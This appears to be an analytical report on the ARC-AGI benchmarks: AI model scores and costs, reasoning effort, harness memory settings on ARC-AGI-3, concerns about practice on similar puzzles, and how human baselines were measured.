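- Each step depends on the one before. In another, the position of every new object depends on where the last one went, so nobody can place the fifth without placing the first four.
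- The context changes the rule. Shapes stack up on the left or the right, depending on a cue such as the colour of their outlines.
- Objects act as symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes in them form a key, which gives the colour for every shape with the same number of holes.

The invented puzzle would be an example of the third kind if cells fell in grids with a blue border and rose in grids with a red one. A solver would then need both movements and a rule for choosing between them. Each extra rule makes the program longer, and with a library of 100 operations, each additional step multiplies the number of programs to search by 100.

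At least two members of the public solved each puzzle that the foundation kept for ARC-AGI-2, but almost all the systems that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 failed. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' system fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so both ARC-AGI-2 scores were effectively zero. The skill o3 had shown with single rules did not extend to combinations of rules.

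### From near zero to 95.8%

The low scores lasted only a few months. The table shows selected results, all from the semi-private set except NVARC's, which is from the private set.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, a competition entry | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
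| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | not given |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

ARC Prize (2025) published the Claude Opus 4.5 result. OpenAI reported the GPT-5.2 figure itself, and IntuitionLabs compares it with 17.6% for the previous model, GPT-5.1.

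Poetiq, a small AI company, got its score by building a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In such a loop, software prompts the model for a solution, checks it and prompts for a better one. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle, so the loop added 23 percentage points and made each puzzle nearly 40 times as expensive. That was still cheaper than Google's own high-effort system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (December 2025) put at 45% and $77.16 a puzzle.

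Costs then fell while scores rose. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 a puzzle, which was slightly higher than Deep Think's February score and about a seventh of the cost.

The newest scores are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, tested on 17 November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. Ten entries since June scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, which could be unusually hard or flawed.

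Scores on these puzzles no longer separate the best models, but they still differ widely among models behind the frontier. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0, listed the next day, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How much longer reasoning adds

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate by comparing a single model at several levels of reasoning effort than by comparing different models, which also vary in size and training. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes such a comparison for Claude Opus 4.8, with the cost per puzzle.

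| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% ($0.67) | 62.2% ($1.68) |
| Medium | 91.5% ($0.91) | 71.7% ($2.39) |
| High | 92.0% ($1.04) | 72.1% ($2.74) |
| Maximum | 92.5% ($2.33) | no score, because requests timed out |

More reasoning helped most on the harder test, where going from low to medium effort added over nine percentage points. Going from medium to high added only 0.4 points, which is half a puzzle out of 120 (a puzzle can have more than one test grid). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this kind of levelling off as typical of reasoning models.

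The foundation runs each test only once, so small differences in score may be luck. Its task-by-task results for Claude Opus 5 on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show how much can change between runs. At maximum effort, the model solved eight puzzles that it had failed at high effort, but failed three that it had solved.

Low effort still allows some reasoning, so these figures do not show how Opus 4.8 would do with none. Models that answer directly give a rough idea. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Together, these results suggest that most of the benefit comes from being able to reason at all, and that extra reasoning adds less and less. But reasoning models also get additional training, which may have included grid puzzles.

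### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation suspects that it did, in the form of the machine-made practice puzzles described earlier. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer could make millions of these puzzles, covering the possible rules so densely that a hidden puzzle would usually resemble one the model had trained on.

The foundation's direct evidence is Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code. The model could have learned the code without deliberate training on similar puzzles, because ARC's puzzles are public and hundreds of competitors have published programs for solving them. Knowing the colour code does not show whether Google generated similar puzzles, how many the model trained on or whether they improved its score. It is also not evidence about other companies' models. *ARC Prize 2025* accepts that the foundation cannot measure the effect of such exposure.

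Experiments with small models show that training on artificial puzzles can help, but that quantity is not enough. NVARC's winning entry relied heavily on artificial puzzles, together with test-time training. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) trained an open model on 36,000 artificial puzzles and about 1,000 real ones. The model's accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a small sample of 47 real puzzles, it went from nine correct answers to eight.

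The generator used only 72 underlying programs, so the model probably learned patterns specific to the generator instead of a general way to solve ARC puzzles. Frontier developers have much larger models and could produce far more varied puzzles, so the experiment does not refute the foundation's suspicion. It does show that heavy practice has to cover the kinds of puzzles on the test, and such practice puzzles are hard to make.

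In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on the small games of ARC-AGI-3. This gap is consistent with a skill specific to grid puzzles, although the games also require exploration. The gap did not last. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline for efficiency on the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

High scores would still mean something if a model had practised on similar puzzles, because each hidden puzzle has its own rule that the model must find. People also improve on intelligence tests with practice. The disagreement is about how different the hidden puzzles are from the ones a model practised on, which outsiders cannot measure without seeing the training data.

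This uncertainty makes the scores weaker evidence about why easy tasks are hard for machines. The failures of base models fit Chollet's account better than the evolutionary one. The later successes have at least two possible explanations. Reasoning models may have become able to adapt, or developers may have supplied so much relevant experience that the models had little need to adapt. CompressARC and test-time training show that machines can adapt to some of these puzzles, but not how much frontier models do.

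### What hidden puzzles can still rule out

How well hidden puzzles guard against memorised answers depends on who has had access to them. To limit leaks from the semi-private set, ARC Prize bars developers from keeping the data and turns off web search during tests.

One safeguard is to compare scores on public and hidden puzzles, because a model that had memorised the public answers would do much better on the public set. If the hidden puzzles had also leaked, the gap would shrink. The foundation calibrated the two ARC-AGI-2 sets to be about equally difficult, and it accepts outside entries only if their two scores are within three percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, it allows a gap of ten points. Akyürek and colleagues' entry scored 62.8% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of more than 15 points.

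Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort solved 114 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (95%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The difference is five or six puzzles, which could easily be chance. Memorised public answers therefore cannot explain most of the model's success, since it did nearly as well on puzzles whose answers were never public.

The fully private puzzles are more secure, but the strongest models have not attempted them. Competition entries must run offline within 12 hours on modest hardware, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not hand over their models for this. The best private score in the 2025 competition was NVARC's 24%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% for 2026, the last year of official competition on this test.

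Keeping test puzzles secret does not prevent developers from training models on similar ones, so *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the hidden puzzles in future tests should be clearly different from any published ones.

Another approach is to test whether a model understands the rule behind its answer. *PotARCin* (2026) includes 50 new handmade puzzles and tests each rule in five ways, one of which is producing the output grid. A model may also have to write the rule as a working program, and the test includes example pairs that people have deliberately corrupted. In the invented puzzle, a model that had only learned what outputs tend to look like might draw the right grid but accept an example in which one cell hangs in mid-air.

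## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games with no instructions and no stated goal. A grid puzzle shows the solver everything needed to work out the rule, but players of these games have to find that information for themselves. Frontier models scored below 1% at first, but by September one had scored 99.9%. Models improved greatly in those six months, but the foundation also began testing them with software that let them remember more.

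### How the games work

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The board changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. People see the grid as a picture, but in the official tests models receive it as text.

In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player which object is the bucket, what the keys do or that the pattern needs copying. The only feedback is the changed board and the current level number.

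Each game must have at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that pressing keys at random occasionally solves it. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the chance of this at 1 in 355 for the game ls20. The designers wanted random play to solve later levels no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Every game has several mechanics, or rules for how its objects behave, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who gets through level 1 by luck without learning its mechanics will usually struggle on level 2.

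The designers tried to keep the games free of anything a player might have learned at school or from other games. They allowed core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, but no numbers, letters, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Each game's name is a four-character code because a descriptive title might give away the goal.

They also had a practical check for whether two games were too similar. If a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. For example, if each game needs a 1,000-line program, the shared program could have at most 1,000 lines, which is no more than one game needs on its own. The rule therefore catches only near-duplicates.

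The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and were designed to share few mechanics with them. The foundation never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores a player by how few actions it needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. It calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without adding to its action count.

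RHAE applies part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, using actions as a measure of experience. It counts only experience in the game itself, whereas Chollet's formula would also count what a model had already learned in training.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two in the middle. The score for the level is then

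(human baseline ÷ player's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%.

The sources give different maximum scores for a level. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's prose and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 1.15 (115%). The difference is minor because no game can score more than 100%.

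A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with unfinished levels scoring zero. The total score is the unweighted average of all game scores. The table shows this calculation for a game with five levels, the number used in the paper's examples, and a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each level.

| Level | Weight | Level score | Contribution to the game score |
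|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 25% | 8.3% |

A player who finishes all five levels scores 25%. One who plays equally well but gets stuck after level 3 scores 10%.

A second limit stops fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The game score can't exceed the combined weight of the finished levels, so finishing the first four of five levels earns at most 10/15, or 66.7%. Fast levels can still make up for slow ones if the player finishes both. A player who scores the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

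To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. However, because the levels come in order, a model stopped while still working out level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry the most weight, even if it would have played them well.

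### The first scores

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The figures changed when ARC Prize revised its scoring. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20.

A model can score this low and still complete some levels, because early levels carry very little weight. In a game with six levels, the first counts for only 1/21 of the score. A model that finished the first level of every such game, and no others, using three times the baseline number of actions would score 0.5%. Opus 4.6 may therefore have completed a fair number of tutorial levels, though inefficiently.

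Much simpler programs had done better in a trial competition in the summer of 2025, although on different games. The winning entry, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the board. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the board positions it had reached. Both searched for solutions by exploring as many possibilities as they could.

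### How the early models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines two models released in the months after the launch. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

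The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how to use it to solve the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that turned the bucket by its fourth move, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip or pour paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored zero on the game.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and it wasted moves testing ideas from the wrong game. Elsewhere the models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. This resembles giving a famous riddle's usual answer to an altered version, and it fits the view that models go wrong where their training data strongly suggests the wrong thing.

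Sometimes a model won a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions based on the mistaken theory that a click teleported the active character. Level 1 was easy enough to finish this way, but level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when the theory was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but had trouble choosing one. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus identified the mirroring by its fourth move and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also described the mirror effect, but it kept returning to other possibilities, including Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi.

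The analysis gives examples of these failures but does not count how often each occurred. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis relies on separate runs for that model. The foundation used a different set-up for these runs that prompted the model to describe its thinking, which may have changed how it played.

### The dispute over memory

Scores rose sharply in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, one step below the maximum.

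Five days later, OpenAI published an experiment suggesting that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness gives every model the same short instructions: it is playing a game, its goal is to win, and its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. But a reasoning model does most of its thinking before it writes the reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded this private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

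The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 boards would fit. In a longer game, the model would no longer see its early discoveries.

OpenAI let the model keep its private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated from official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The published scores only compare using both changes with using neither, so they do not show how much each contributed.

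OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it ran the experiment itself on the easier public games. But the two settings contain no information about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI uses them in its own products, and any paying developer can turn them on.

The foundation gives every model the same instructions and tools through a minimal interface, so differences in score should come from the models rather than from a harness builder's insight. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a truly general AI would not need special help with an unfamiliar task, just as human testers start without any preparation.

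The paper supports this with an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The foundation then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were close to all or nothing. On TR87, the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1%, but on BP35 the score stayed at zero. The paper concludes that success on games the builders had seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

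The two examples don't fully support that conclusion. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers worked with, so the Duke harness apparently worked on one new game and failed on another. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board in text form and play well when it had a good way to look back at its earlier moves.

Outside teams soon reported much higher scores with their own harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This is like the program search that solved early grid puzzles, except that the program has to predict what the next action will do. Their 99% comes from Claude Opus 4.8, with a second attempt by the stronger Claude Fable 5 at any game where Opus scored below 80. They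 kept the better result for each game, which inflates the average. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a similar rule, they reached 95.35%.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness that the company offers to developers. The post compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. This probably makes the official score look worse than it should, because that score comes from the hidden games, while outside teams normally have only the public ones.

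In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. These settings differ between companies, which makes comparisons less even, but Chollet considered that acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder read the reply as an admission that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

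### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested the effect of memory on the hidden games by running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the common minimal interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done in July. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each level of reasoning effort.

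| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

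With the adapter, Astra scored close to perfect at every effort setting. Without it, the score depended heavily on effort, and each run cost more. A model that has to reinterpret the board on every turn uses much of its reasoning to repeat earlier work, so the extra effort may mostly have made up for lost memory.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 percentage points, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning for it to preserve. The gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handles a long history. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

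At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

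Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it invented for that game, which was closer to algebra than to English. In s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers. Other notes in the same game recorded which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, it logged the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing.

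ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. In the earlier replays, by contrast, GPT-5.5 could not settle on a theory, and Opus 4.7 adopted false ones. Good notes matter most in the Standard harness, where they are the main connection between turns.

When ARC Prize also let Astra run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own tools. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols' moves. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize does not compare these runs with the human results because the human testers could not run code.

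Success at these games does not show that a model can handle every unfamiliar situation. As ARC Prize points out, each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. The foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar artificial games, although the differences between the public and hidden games make it harder to train for the hidden ones.

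Later models have also scored higher with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness, at 81.2%. Scores with the adapter are now too close to the maximum to separate the best models. The Standard harness still separates them, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

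### What the early scores measured

In the headline comparison at launch, people scored 100% and models scored 0.26%. The people remembered why they had made each move, while the models, at least in OpenAI's case, did not. The scores were accurate for the models as tested, but they were weaker evidence that the models could not learn an unfamiliar game, because a model that cannot keep its reasoning will look like a poor learner even if it can learn.

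This also affects the three failure modes. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will find it harder to connect what one key did on move 4 with what another did on move 6. GPT-5.5's habit of returning to ideas it had already considered could also come from starting its reasoning from scratch each turn. Opus 4.7's false theories are harder to explain this way, because it held on to them for too long.

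The models themselves must also have become much better at playing under the common interface's restrictions, because scores there rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by December. It is unclear how much the March models would have gained from better memory, and no single factor can convert the old scores into new ones, because the gain varies. Better memory tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. For Astra on the hidden games, the adapter multiplied the score by 5.6 at low effort but by only 1.6 at maximum effort.

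The gap between GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and on the games is now also weaker evidence that the model has a skill specific to grid puzzles. Some of the gap was probably due to the harness, because the model has to remember things from one turn to the next in the games but not in a grid puzzle, which fits into a single question.

### Small models in the 2026 competition

The ARC Prize 2026 competition also tests whether specially built systems can cope with unseen games. Entrants could design a harness for ARC-AGI-3, but their systems had to play hidden games offline on limited hardware, so they could not use commercial frontier models.

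At the end of June, ARC Prize gave its first interim award to "The Duck", an entry by Tufa Labs. It used a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python code. The team found that giving the model hand-built tools hurt performance, and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-placed entry had several extra components, including one that chose between candidate moves, but its best run had all of them switched off.

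Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to the 4 December results that Faisal reports. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, four teams passed the 85% target on the private puzzles. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and any scripts it may need again. The files remain when older parts of the conversation no longer fit into the model's memory. The system does not train on the test games, so everything it learns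 about a game is in the conversation or in those files.

These results go against the foundation's conclusion in March that tailored harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. By December, a system built for ARC-AGI-3 could score over 70% on games its makers had never seen. The foundation's other objection still applies. A high score for such a system does not show how much is due to the model and how much to the people who built the harness. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools suggests that the model accounted for much of its system's score.

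## How well people do on these tests

Reported human scores on ARC-AGI-1 are 98%, 76%, 64% or 60%, depending on who took the test, which puzzles they attempted and how many tries they had. Scores on the later tests vary similarly. ARC Prize's 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 combines the results of hundreds of people, each of whom saw only some of the items. The average participant scored roughly half to two-thirds of that.

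### Selected testers and crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

Two people tried the 100 original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, one solved 97% and the other 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that ARC Prize's reports give no further information about these two people, so there is no reason to think they were typical.

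In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger group of 1,729 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most received five random puzzles from either the 400 public training puzzles or the 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. Each person earned $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. The table shows the average share of people who solved a puzzle.

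| Attempts allowed | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

Models get two attempts, so the fairest human score to compare with theirs is 60.2%. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%, in a table that was supposed to contain only two-attempt scores.

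About a quarter of the people who received evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. The three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved every one.

Scores also varied widely between people. A third of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About one in ten wrong answers was a copy of a grid already on the screen, which may mean some people were not trying very hard.

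LeGris and colleagues distinguish how well people typically do for a given payment from what they are able to do. Only about ten people tried each of the 800 puzzles, but 790 of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

A second attempt raised the crowd workers' score on the evaluation puzzles by about a quarter, but raised the score of Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o software by only about a tenth. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. However, people knew their first answer was wrong when they tried again, whereas the software chose its answers by a vote among the programs it had already written.

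### How a panel can score 100% when nobody in it does

Suppose ten people attempt the same 100 puzzles. Five of them solve exactly the odd-numbered puzzles, and the other five solve exactly the even-numbered ones. Each person scores 50%, but the panel scores 100% if a puzzle counts as solved when anyone on the panel solves it. A model that solved 80 puzzles would score 30 percentage points above every person and 20 points below the panel.

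Real people's successes overlap more than in this example, so pooling their answers helps less. But the makers of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 also removed items that too few people had solved. If the ten people had faced another 20 puzzles that none of them could solve, their average would have been 42% and the panel's score 83%. Dropping those 20 puzzles brings the scores back to 50% and 100%. Under such a rule, the panel always scores 100%, however able its members are, because at least one of them has solved every remaining puzzle.

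Pooling results helps models too. Combined, Claude Opus 5's runs at high and maximum effort would solve 117 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, three more than the better run alone.

### The average on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people for ARC-AGI-2 between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked in a conference room, each alone at a computer. They came from a range of occupations, and how well they did was not clearly related to their jobs or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

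The paper and the launch post give several averages:

- 62% of all attempts succeeded, counting candidate puzzles that did not make it into the test.
- 66% succeeded on the puzzles in the finished collection, or 75% if every puzzle counts equally.
- The launch post gives 60% for the average person.

None of these figures is clearly the human average for the 120 semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The 66% and 75% figures appear to include results from the public training set, where Chollet and colleagues put puzzles that most people solved easily.

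*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates the missing figure from a chart in the paper. On average, about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people typically attempted each puzzle, which gives an average of 53% with nine people and 48% with ten. These figures are approximate because the number of people who attempted the semi-private puzzles may have been different. With eight people per puzzle, the average would be 60%, as in the launch post.

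The study's rules probably made people score lower than they could have. A participant who was stuck could keep working for $5 or move on to a new puzzle, and half of all successful attempts took 2.2 minutes or less. According to the forum post, someone who wanted to earn as much as possible in 90 minutes should have skipped the hard puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who looked at one briefly and skipped it lowered the average.

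The rule that two people must solve each puzzle only weakly guarantees that the puzzle is easy. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed. The forum post reports more than 300 candidate puzzles that fewer than two people solved, so some equally hard ones probably passed by chance.

The post also suggests that some puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize acknowledges that some are ambiguous and gives this as one reason for allowing two attempts. The problem is probably rare, because GPT-6.2 later solved 95.8% of the semi-private puzzles, which would be very unlikely if many of the answers depended on luck.

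### How long a puzzle takes

Sources disagree about how long people need to complete an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an average of about 5 minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

The number of test grids does not explain the difference. About a third of the puzzles tested had more than one test grid, and the average was roughly 1.35. Even if 2.7 minutes were the time for a single grid, the average puzzle would take less than four minutes. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes with a description of the study that produced it.

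The 30-second figure for ARC-AGI-1 also looks doubtful. LeGris and colleagues found that people spent an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on training puzzles and 6 minutes 39 seconds on evaluation puzzles. People spent much of this time drawing the answer cell by cell, but on puzzles they solved, their pauses for thought alone averaged 1 minute 6 seconds for training puzzles and 1 minute 37 seconds for evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder, but published measurements do not support the claim that they take ten times as long.

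### First attempts at ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, people had to learn a whole game on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The paper excludes some low-effort sessions, which might explain the difference, but neither source says so.

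Participants did not know the test had anything to do with AI. They earned about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could restart a level but could not return to a game after leaving it. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. If fewer than two of the ten or so players finished a game, the designers revised or dropped it.

Results varied widely among the 25 public games. The table gives six of them.

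| Game | Players | Finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across the 25 games, people finished 145 of the 342 playthroughs they started, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, and the hidden games are even harder.

Finishing is a strict standard, and many people came close. In bp35, two people completed all nine levels, and another eight completed at least six. In sp80, by contrast, several players completed only one of the six levels.

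Samples this small can't show precisely how hard a game is. If five out of ten people finish a game, the share of the public who could finish it might be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Other tests that are easy for humans have the same problem. SimpleBench's human baseline comes from nine people, and *Humanity's First Exam* used four people per question.

People probably gave up on many games before reaching their limit. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed, while successful ones lasted 8.1 minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, a participant could earn more by moving on to an easier game.

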